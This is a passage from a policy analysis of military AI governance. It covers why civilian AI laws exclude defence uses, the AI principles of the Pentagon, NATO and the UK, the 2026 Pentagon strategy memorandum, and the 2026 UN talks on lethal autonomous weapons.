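Defenders can answer that this is enough if states take the review seriously. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians should fail it, whatever the cause, and a ministry can demand good data through its contracts. But both depend on the ministry's own diligence, whereas the AI Act gives outside authorities power over sellers.

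The argument also depends on the assumption that only one of the two bodies of law can apply to a system. The UN General Assembly has since affirmed that human rights law and humanitarian law both apply to military AI, so two sets of rules can govern the same system. It is less clear whether product safety rules would combine as easily with the law of war. For example, a duty to tell people that an AI system is assessing them makes sense for job applications, but in an ambush it would warn the targets.

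The critics conceded more on military uses than their campaign language suggests. ECNL's counter-draft, which seven other organisations endorsed, kept an exclusion for operations with "military or defence implications" under the EU's foreign and security policy, and added explicit references to humanitarian law and human rights law. ECNL opposed a blanket exemption for national security and wanted governments to show that each exemption was strictly necessary and proportionate.

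Defenders of the exclusion can't use the law of war to justify leaving out national security, because an intelligence service that monitors residents in peacetime is not fighting an armed conflict. Slovenia relied on Article 4(2) alone to justify the national security exclusion.

### Were other talks already dealing with it?

One explanation is that diplomats already had a separate forum for military AI, so general texts could leave the subject to them. The UN adopted its civilian resolution, which excluded military uses, nine months before its military one in 2024, so the exclusion came first even though the two look like a division of labour. Talks on autonomous weapons had been going on for about a decade by then, but most military AI fell outside them because it is not a weapon.

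The EU also had something like a separate track. On 18 November 2022, the day they agreed their position on the AI Act, governments approved the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2022/2269* (2022), which funded a project on responsible AI for peace and security. The first part of the project was to produce teaching material for civilian AI developers. That may be useful, but it doesn't replace rules for defence ministries.

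Campaigners argued the opposite while the two European negotiations were under way. *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), an ECNL article published by EDRi, warned that each text might exclude military and security uses and leave "a huge regulatory gap" between them. It promoted a proposal by staff of ECNL and the campaign Stop Killer Robots for risk and impact assessments before AI systems for these uses are deployed and throughout their use. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, published shortly before the convention's last negotiating session, also called on negotiators to reject blanket exemptions.

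Defenders of the exclusion would say that arms control specialists are better placed to write military rules than officials who work on consumer products, and that a general text could interfere with the specialists' work. That is reasonable if the specialists do produce rules. A more cautious drafter could have made the exclusion expire, or come up for review, if they didn't.

### Do armed forces need the secrecy?

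Neither Slovenia's stated reasons nor the convention's explanatory report relies on secrecy. The closest official statement is Recital 24 of the AI Act, which refers to the operational needs of national security work and the national rules that already govern it, so most of the argument has to be inferred. The Act requires providers to register many high-risk systems and open their files to inspectors. If these rules covered military systems, a register describing each targeting system would give foreign intelligence services valuable information.

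The negotiators faced a milder version of this problem with the police, and addressed it with exceptions. Under a compromise in the October 2023 note, police, migration, asylum and border authorities would register their real-world tests of high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. The police could also test a system without people's consent if asking for it would make the test impossible and the test did not harm those people. Vogiatzoglou notes that the final Act has several other exceptions for law enforcement.

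So secrecy can justify a closed register without justifying a full exclusion. Defenders of the exclusion can fairly reply that the same compromise let civilian market authorities inspect tests without warning. Few defence ministries would let those inspectors into a classified laboratory, and a leak could do far more damage than in a police case. But a government could appoint inspectors with security clearance. The secrecy argument also doesn't apply to the many military systems that aren't secret, such as software for ordering spare parts.

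### Would governments otherwise have refused to sign?

The last explanation is diplomatic. The United States proposed the UN's first AI resolution and China co-sponsored it, which is hard to imagine if the text had limited either country's armed forces. The resolution doesn't give this as a reason for its limited scope, so this is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

There is better evidence that the Council of Europe worried about signatures in general. According to Stoyanova, its early feasibility study proposed a looser "framework" convention as one option, and listed states' greater willingness to join as one of the advantages. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a later report by the news site Euractiv that the United States had asked for the text to be drafted behind closed doors. Anonymous sources told Euractiv that the United States had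 put pressure on the secretariat, which had a diplomatic interest in an American signature. The United States was among the first to sign, in September 2024.

None of this directly concerns the defence clause. The first draft, from June 2022, excluded defence months before the reports about closed drafting. The chair may have expected objections from the United States or European governments, or may simply have copied the Statute. EU governments also broadened the AI Act's exclusion, although no rival power took part in those negotiations.

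The need for agreement justifies the exclusion better than critics tend to admit. A treaty that protects job applicants and welfare claimants in many countries is worth having even if it does not cover those countries' armies. But the same need could excuse almost any exclusion, so it matters whether a narrower one was possible. The drafts of July and December 2023 contained narrower options, at least for national security, and none survived. Defenders can take that as a sign that governments would not have accepted a narrower exclusion. The records that would confirm this, or show that only one or two governments objected to the narrower options, are still confidential.

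## What do defence ministries' own AI principles require?

The main Western defence principles require armed forces to keep people responsible for AI systems, test those systems for defined uses, and understand how they work, but they forbid almost nothing. The US Department of Defense adopted five principles in February 2020, NATO adopted six in October 2021, and the UK Ministry of Defence published five in June 2022. All three sets apply to office software as well as weapons, so they formally cover most of the military systems that civilian texts leave out.

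### What the three sets say

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed the Pentagon's principles in 2019. The Department of Defense (2021) restated the adopted version in a memorandum to its senior leaders:

- Responsible: staff exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
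- Traceable: relevant personnel understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- Governable: the department designs systems so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

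The Board's draft was stricter in two places. ANSI (2019), the US standards body, reported that the Board also wanted people to be responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, and wanted the department to avoid bias that would inadvertently harm people. The adopted text omits outcomes and harm to people, and asks officials only to "minimize" bias. The British principles require accountability for outcomes. That requirement may change little for commanders, who can already be held to account under military law. It could matter more for the official who bought a faulty system or the engineer who chose its training data.

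NATO's AI principles resemble the Pentagon's five, but NATO adds lawfulness as the first principle. It commits members to develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law, "as applicable". The Pentagon instead describes its principles as building on its existing legal obligations, which still apply. NATO calls its principles a baseline because some members already had their own.

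When NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, it kept all six principles. It also wrote that responsible adoption should reflect the UN General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI". The Assembly had not yet adopted a resolution on military AI, so NATO presumably meant the March 2024 resolution, which excludes military uses.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, contains instructions for applying them.

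Human-centricity is the least familiar of these principles in a military text. Under JSP 936, project teams must identify everyone a system affects, and the directive's examples include "targets of military action". Teams must then assess the effects on each group and show that the benefits outweigh the harms. They therefore have to write down who might suffer from their system, which neither the Pentagon's nor NATO's principles require. This does not give the targets a right, since the directive distinguishes harmful effects from intended military ones.

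### How they compare with the OECD's principles

| Subject | OECD, 2019 (revised 2024) | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | UK, 2022 and JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Robust, secure and safe systems | Testing within defined uses | Testing within defined uses, with certification | "Demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" |
| Traceability | Yes | For "relevant personnel" | Yes, through review and validation | Understanding for "relevant individuals" |
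| Accountability | Whoever builds or runs the system | Staff, for development, deployment and use | "Clear human responsibility" | People, including for outcomes |
| Bias | Fairness and non-discrimination | Minimise unintended bias | Minimise unintended bias | Mitigate unintended bias and harm |
| Ability to stop a system | Since 2024 | Yes | Yes | In JSP 936, not in the principles |
| Respect for the law | Yes | Not one of the five | Yes | In JSP 936, not in the principles |
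| Privacy | Yes | Not one of the five | Only through human rights law | In JSP 936, not in the principles |
| A way to challenge results | Yes | No | No | "Avenues for redress", under an internal policy |
| Openness to the public | Yes | No | Not specified | As far as security allows |

Defence ministries' AI principles overlap most with general AI principles on engineering, because a reliable, well-documented system is useful to a bank and an air force for much the same reasons.

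Military AI principles already included the ability to switch a system off in 2020, four years before the OECD added a similar principle to its civilian text. Armed forces have a strong reason to want an off switch, because a malfunctioning weapon can kill the people who launched it.

The defence texts' weakest provisions are those for people outside the chain of command. The OECD's text would allow a rejected recruit to challenge an AI system's result, but the Pentagon promises an understanding of the system only to "relevant personnel", who need not include the recruit. JSP 936 goes further by requiring "clearly signposted avenues for redress" where AI may affect human well-being. But the details are in an internal policy that the ministry hasn't published, so outsiders can't tell who may seek redress or what they can obtain.

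Privacy is not a principle in any of the three sets. The Pentagon's 2021 memorandum mentions privacy and civil liberties in its introduction and gives the department's privacy office a place on the working group that would carry out the principles. Separate laws also protect privacy. But a system for monitoring a country's own residents could be well tested, traceable, free of unintended bias and easy to switch off, and so meet most of what the Pentagon's principles require.

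Defence ministries differ in how much they publish, partly because of secrecy. The UK publishes more than most, including its directive and the minutes of its ethics panel. But according to the Centre for Military Ethics, it has not published the second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk.

The table omits the EU because it has no defence AI principles. The closest equivalent is the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by volunteers from defence ministries, universities and arms companies such as Airbus, Thales and MBDA. They describe it as "food for thought" and say it places no obligation on member states.

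Its most useful part is a survey of civilian standards that armed forces might adapt. The working group found that most standards for trustworthy AI still cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, while defence also needs standards for other methods. It also found few that address problems particular to defence, such as scarce data, or risk to a mission as distinct from risk to safety. These gaps give some support to the argument that armed forces need their own rules. But the group took its definition of AI from the EU AI Act and most of its list of roles from civilian standards, so it evidently thought much of the civilian work would also apply to defence.

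### How a principle becomes a weapons review

A principle such as "governable" gives an engineer very little guidance. The Pentagon's clearest attempt to turn its principles into a procedure is Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, last updated in January 2023. Under the directive, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and any AI in these weapons must be consistent with the five principles.

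Suppose the US Army wants a drone that searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks them without further approval. In addition to the standard weapons review, the directive requires these steps:

1. Before formal development, three senior officials must approve the project: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
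2. Testers must check that the drone works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input.
3. Operators need adequate training, and controls that a trained person can readily understand.
4. Before the army fields the drone, senior officials must approve it again. This time the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.
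5. If the drone's behaviour later changes, for example because its software has gone on learning, the testers must evaluate it again.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive. An earlier act requires notice within 30 days if the Pentagon changes the directive. The Pentagon must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

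A US government paper of August 2018 described "appropriate" as "a flexible term" and explained that no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation. The directive also doesn't require a person to operate the weapon or approve each target. People can exercise their judgment earlier, when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The drone in the example could therefore meet the directive's requirement.

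Supporters of this standard have a good practical argument. A gun that defends a ship against missiles has to fire within seconds, while a drone searching for vehicles may have an hour, so one rule for both would probably be wrong for one of them. But the standard doesn't specify how long an operator must have to intervene or how often a weapon may misidentify a vehicle, so it's hard to say in advance what would fail to meet it. Most of the directive's practical value seems to come from the testing and the two approvals, and much less from the phrase people usually quote.

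The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, and it exempts cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms and software that isn't part of a weapon. The five principles cover an AI system that recommends targets, but the directive doesn't require three senior officials to approve such a system. A tool that proposes hundreds of targets to a busy headquarters can therefore get less scrutiny than a drone that attacks one vehicle.

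### How the UK approves military AI

British policy requires "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, sets the British, American and NATO wordings side by side. The British phrase also depends on what is appropriate in the context, and JSP 936 specifies no minimum level of involvement either, although "control" sounds stricter than "judgment".

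The larger difference is that the review under JSP 936 covers decision-support tools, image recognition for surveillance and even language models in human resources, though not low-risk uses of common office assistants. Project teams must rate the ethical risk of each use. The riskiest proposals go to the ministry's Second Permanent Secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. The lowest-risk proposals stay within the part of the ministry that made them. If the risk is high enough, teams must refer AI that contributes to physical attacks, or that is novel or contentious, to the ministry's central AI policy unit.

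The rating depends on the risk that remains once the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". This is standard in risk management, but a team that overestimates how many of the software's mistakes its operators will catch will report too low a risk, and may then need approval only from a less senior official.

JSP 936 contains firm duties. If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, the people responsible must safely halt the system's development or deployment until they can manage the risk. But teams may "tailor" requirements that a particular application can't meet, provided they assess and manage the added risk. The cover note says the directive is in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished.

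A year later, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reported that this work was still at "a formative stage". Seventeen defence bodies had each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, and more than half of the ministry's organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. The senior officers submit yearly statements backed by auditable evidence, but they don't test or certify systems themselves. The report is a summary and doesn't disclose how many projects were stopped or changed, so it doesn't show whether these measures have made the ministry's AI safer.

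### Are any uses forbidden?

JSP 936 does not list unacceptable systems, because the ministry reasons that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. The ministry accepts that some ideas might be impossible to carry out ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team could find an acceptable way. The EU AI Act, by contrast, prohibits some civilian uses outright.

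The United States came closer to the EU's approach in October 2024, when the Biden White House issued its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. It applied to national security systems, including those of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Among other things, it prohibited them from using AI to:

- track or target people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
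- infer a person's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- remove human involvement from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

Some of these are really conditions. For example, software could estimate civilian casualties as long as trained people supervised it and the military tested it. The framework also left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. But the framework's limits on tracking people were much more specific than anything in the Pentagon's five principles.

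It is unclear whether the framework still applies. The Biden administration prepared it under a broader AI order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's Executive Order 14179 then told officials to review policies made under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new one. Neither Trump's order nor the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, which cites it, mentions the framework, so neither shows that the framework was formally repealed or that anyone still enforces its prohibitions.

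### What Hegseth's memorandum changed

Pete Hegseth issued the strategy as a memorandum on 9 January 2026. It was one of three that day on AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the memorandum, the Department of War (2026) redefined "responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

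Under the new definition of "responsible", the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and it must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In 2020 the word described how the department's own staff should behave, but it now describes the products the department buys and the terms on which companies sell them.

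The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment had until early July 2026 to put the "any lawful use" clause into the Pentagon's AI contracts. The clause removes suppliers' restrictions, but humanitarian law and the Pentagon's own policies still apply. A lawful use can still breach the five principles, for example if nobody has tested the system properly.

The strategy lists "blockers" to eliminate in data sharing, security authorisations, testing and certification, contracting and hiring, along with "other policies" that inhibit rapid experimentation. Defense One reported that the strategy treats responsible AI and ethical considerations as blockers, which overstates the text. But the report is partly right, because the list includes testing, which is how the department would show that a system is reliable.

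Other orders in the memorandum are hard to reconcile with the 2020 principles. Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves very little time for testing. He wants three million staff to be given leading models to experiment with, while the reliability principle calls for "explicit, well-defined uses". One of his seven priority projects would develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and such software can fall outside Directive 3000.09.

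Hegseth's justification is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Delay does carry risks, since an army that waits two years to approve a model will be using one that is much less capable, and often less reliable, than its replacement. But the memorandum contains no evidence for the comparison, and the balance of risks surely differs between software that drafts letters and software that helps choose targets.

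### Which principles are still in force?

The five Pentagon principles appear to be formally in force. The January memorandum doesn't mention them or Directive 3000.09, and it repeals nothing by name. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, a Department of Defense news article, now carries a notice that it belongs to a historical collection and may be outdated, but the notice doesn't withdraw the policy.

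The Pentagon's AI principles are still vulnerable. Hegseth told the department's chief digital and AI office to make all existing AI guidance consistent with his memorandum. Officials could rewrite the principles to comply, or leave them in place and stop applying them. The principles are safest where Directive 3000.09 refers to them, because the Pentagon would have to tell Congress if it changed the directive.

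The Congressional Research Service still described the directive as current policy in March 2026. But Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". The directive is department policy, not statute, so the board could plausibly claim the power to waive the directive's reviews, even without the urgent military need that the directive requires for a waiver. The memorandum doesn't address this conflict. The board can't waive the reporting duties that Congress has imposed, but it might argue that it need not report its own waivers because they are not made "under" the directive.

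The United States has committed to NATO's AI principles as well as the Pentagon's own five. NATO's principles are political and not legally binding, but the US accepted them as a member, and NATO hasn't withdrawn them. NATO also set up a review board to help members put them into practice (NATO, 2022). If the Pentagon dropped its own principles, the US would still have promised its allies lawful, reliable and governable AI.

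The UK's 2022 principles and JSP 936 remain in place while the Ministry of Defence revises its approach. In December 2025, officials told the ministry's ethics panel that an update was a chance to reaffirm the principles, according to the *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2025). Panel members wanted more emphasis on ways for people to disagree with a machine. They had last met in February and asked to meet more often.

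The tone had changed by June 2026. In the UK Ministry of Defence's letter *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the defence secretary, the Chief of the Defence Staff and three other senior leaders told staff to adopt AI faster than the country's adversaries and to "be bold". The letter's 22 planned actions included a single line on developing the ministry's legal and ethical framework. A new taskforce for getting AI to the front line is exempt from "standard financial and procedural controls", according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. The government says the taskforce will work within "strict policies and assurance processes", but doesn't specify whether the exemption covers the approvals in JSP 936.

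## Have international talks on military AI produced binding rules?

No international talks have yet produced a binding rule written for military AI. Existing law, including humanitarian law, still applies, and governments have agreed on several voluntary texts. Only the talks on lethal autonomous weapons have a realistic chance of leading to a treaty, and in November 2026 their members put off deciding whether the result should be binding.

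Anyone who defends the military exclusion on the ground that other forums deal with the subject has to rely on these five processes:

| Process | Mandate | Who takes part | Scope | Output | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 | The convention's 128 parties | Lethal autonomous weapons | 11 principles (2019), agreed elements of an instrument (2026) | None so far |
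| Political Declaration, 2023 | None from any international body | The US and other endorsers, 58 states by November 2024 | All military AI | Ten measures | Voluntary |
| Summits on responsible military AI, 2023 to 2026 | Set by the host governments | Governments that choose to attend | All military AI | Three documents | Voluntary |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI | The Assembly's general power to make recommendations | All UN members, by majority vote | All military AI | Requests for reports and informal talks | Recommendations |
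| US–China statements, November 2026 | None | Two presidents | AI in military decisions | Separate accounts, no joint text | None |

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. It is a sensible place to look for binding rules because it has produced some before. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons were common.

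Diplomats held informal CCW meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. Humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons under these principles, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them. States should review new weapons, assess risks during design, guard against theft by terrorists and avoid describing the weapons as if they were human. The principles also protect peaceful uses of the technology. Most of them restated what states already accepted, and none prohibits any weapon.

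The group moved slowly towards a treaty, as its mandates show. In 2021 its members told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The last phrase left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, a declaration or something else, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same document.

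The Dutch chair then spent two and a half years revising a "rolling text" with the delegations. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), warned that no part had consensus until the whole text did, so a government could accept a paragraph for two years and still reject it in the last week. In a machine-made transcript of a September 2026 meeting, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

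The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, which means only that no country present objected. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to it, but that is the convention's whole membership. Even so, Russia, China and the United Kingdom all welcomed the report within days.

According to the chair's summary, the report contains:

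- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon
- a statement that humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and restrictions
- a requirement of human judgment and control, to ensure that attacks are lawful
- measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life
- measures on responsibility and accountability

This is more than the 2019 principles contained. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged it a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, although it thought the text understated the progress. But governments disagree about what they accepted. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant human control of a weapon. Russia's delegate said that human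 control was important, but that each state should decide what form it takes.

### What happened at the November 2026 review conference

The report went to the convention's review conference in Geneva, where the parties had to decide what to do with it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count of supporters halfway through the week. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they made up about three-quarters of its members.

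A majority of that size was not enough under the consensus rule. The conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the meeting's last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the meeting was closed, so parts of his account rest on what delegates told him. He describes supporters giving up one element after another. The proposed "protocol", which would have been a binding treaty, became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol". Then the presumption was dropped. At about two in the morning, the screen showed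 a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions, and by half past three both had been removed.

Løvold also blames the United States in his headline, and activists quoted by ABC News accused both countries of blocking stronger language. But every refusal he describes in the final hours came from Russia. He says the United States weakened the text earlier in the process, a less specific charge, and his account leaves unclear whether Washington would have accepted "negotiate" if Moscow had.

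In 2021, the group was to elaborate "possible measures". Under the new mandate, it is to elaborate an instrument, with a date attached. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road", an understandable criticism given that the verb is unchanged. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Two more years of talks could still end in a protocol, but the new mandate makes it no harder for the same two governments to prevent one.

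### Is the consensus rule the problem?

Any party can use the rule to block procedural decisions as well as substantive ones. In November 2024, the convention's annual meeting had to continue informally because Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure without restrictions on observers (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Russia also blocked the agenda on the first day of the 2026 conference.

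The case for the consensus rule is that it keeps the main military powers in the talks. A treaty that Russia, China and the United States reject wouldn't restrain the armies most likely to field autonomous weapons in large numbers. The United Kingdom made a version of this argument in September when it asked for a mandate with "broad support" that preserved the consensus. Russia instead argued that there was no convincing case for any new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

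Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty can negotiate one outside the CCW, and Løvold thinks they will have to. Willing governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW failed to ban them. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. But most other countries joined the landmine treaty, and the trade in those mines shrank to very little, so a treaty can have effects without the great powers. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty because they wanted mines on their own borders. An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would face the same pressure, probably sooner, since drones are already much more important than mines in that war.

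How many governments would join is uncertain. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the rolling text, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 a year later. Those governments supported negotiations inside the CCW, some perhaps because they expected the great powers to take part.

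### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. By late November 2024, 58 states, including the United States, had endorsed it, but China, Russia and India had not.

It covers much more than the CCW talks do, including decision-support systems, intelligence and personnel software. Endorsing states should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train staff to recognise automation bias, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's principles, and both contain the phrase "explicit, well-defined uses". Most endorsers without defence principles of their own had probably never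 accepted such a list before.

The declaration is voluntary and has no inspections, complaints procedure or duty to report. The February draft included a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the November text omitted it. So a voluntary text negotiated separately can also be weakened, even without a consensus rule or a Russian delegation.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain at about the same time. Attendance and signatures have moved in opposite directions from what the hosts must have hoped:

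| Summit | Document | Who endorsed it | Who declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 states, including the US and China | Israel attended but did not sign; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 states, including the US | China, and about 30 others that attended |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 states attending | The US and China |

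The Hague document was short and general, and mostly called for further talks. The two later documents said more about risk assessment, testing, training and human responsibility. The number of signatories may have fallen because governments are less willing to sign more specific texts, or because the United States changed its position on such agreements after President Trump returned to office. Either could plausibly explain the American refusal in 2026, but only the first could explain China's refusal in 2024. The summits have now lost the United States and China, whose participation made the first one notable.

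### What the General Assembly has added

The General Assembly doesn't require consensus, so Russia can't block its resolutions. In December 2024 it adopted the military AI resolution described earlier, with 159 votes in favor and only Russia and North Korea against. The Netherlands and South Korea had proposed it, which brought the subject of their summits to a body where every UN member has a vote. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. A second resolution a year later called for informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026.

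Neither resolution started negotiations or created a permanent body. Military AI has no equivalent of the standing scientific panel on civilian AI, so governments discuss it without a shared assessment of the evidence.

The Assembly also votes each year on autonomous weapons. Its resolution 79/62, of December 2024, passed by 166 votes to 3 and led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. Governments that don't belong to the CCW took part, and the discussions covered human rights and ethical questions that the Geneva talks mostly avoid. The votes show how isolated Russia is on the subject, but the resolutions create no obligations, and a government can vote for one and then oppose a treaty in Geneva.

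### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without explaining them. In China's account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That wording is broader than Bessent's because it doesn't single out military decisions.

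Without a joint text, nobody can tell what either side promised. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every strike, or that a general approved the weapon two years earlier, which Directive 3000.09 already allows.

After Xi met President Biden in November 2024, both governments published accounts in which the leaders affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That affirmation was not binding either, but it was in writing and concerned a single decision. The 2026 statement covers far more but commits the two countries to less. It may still be useful if officials turn it into a written text, and the two governments had already announced a dialogue on AI in September.

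### What the talks would leave out even if they succeeded

If the CCW parties agree on a binding protocol in 2028 based on the September 2026 report, it would cover weapons "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. It would not cover a system in which software proposes a target and an officer approves it, because a human has intervened, even if the officer approves the target without scrutiny.

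The boundary may be less firm than this suggests. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the final text refers to weapons and components "operating together". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, argues that the new wording could cover sensors and analysis software that only feed data to an autonomous weapon. In a modern network, the sensor that finds a target and the program that checks it can change from one attack to the next. Under a literal reading, anything *capable* of contributing might count as part of a weapon, and states might then have to review it as such. The chair said the new words meant the same as the old ones. Sari doubts this and thinks the question will come up again in any negotiation.

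If his broad reading prevailed, the protocol could cover a program that recognises vehicles in drone footage when its output goes straight to a drone that fires by itself. It would not cover the same program when its output goes to an officer's screen. The program would need the same training data and have the same error rate in both cases, so a rule about data or testing that applied only in the first would be hard to justify on safety grounds, though easy to justify because the talks were only ever about autonomous weapons.

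Intelligence work is further from the CCW's subject, because an agency that uses AI to monitor a population in peacetime isn't using a weapon. The Political Declaration and the summits include military intelligence, but they add little on privacy and no enforceable rules.

All five processes address states, and suppliers get the least attention. A protocol might require a government to test a weapon or keep records, and the government would probably pass some of that work to the manufacturer by contract. None of the existing texts places direct duties on the company that trains a general-purpose model, or addresses whether it may restrict what an army does with the model. The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people. This would be a much stronger rule than any in the September report, but it would not change the supplier's position either.

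The broader forums have produced only voluntary texts, and the one forum that might produce a binding text has the narrowest scope. Separate talks partly fill the gap for autonomous weapons, where governments have at least agreed on a description and some common elements. For decision support, they fill it only if voluntary commitments count.

### Can voluntary rules change what armies do?

It is reasonable to argue that the wording agreed in these talks can constrain governments. Governments don't usually negotiate until 3:30 a.m. over words they expect to ignore. Türkiye would have had no reason to record its interpretation of "human judgment" if it thought the phrase could never be held against it. Military lawyers can cite agreed wording, and allies can use it to raise difficult questions.

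In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China, which had avoided such commitments for years, affirmed the same idea in a statement with the United States two years later. This is evidence that a norm can spread to a rival power without a treaty, but weaker evidence that any of the four countries changed its practice, because none was known to be planning to let a machine make the decision.

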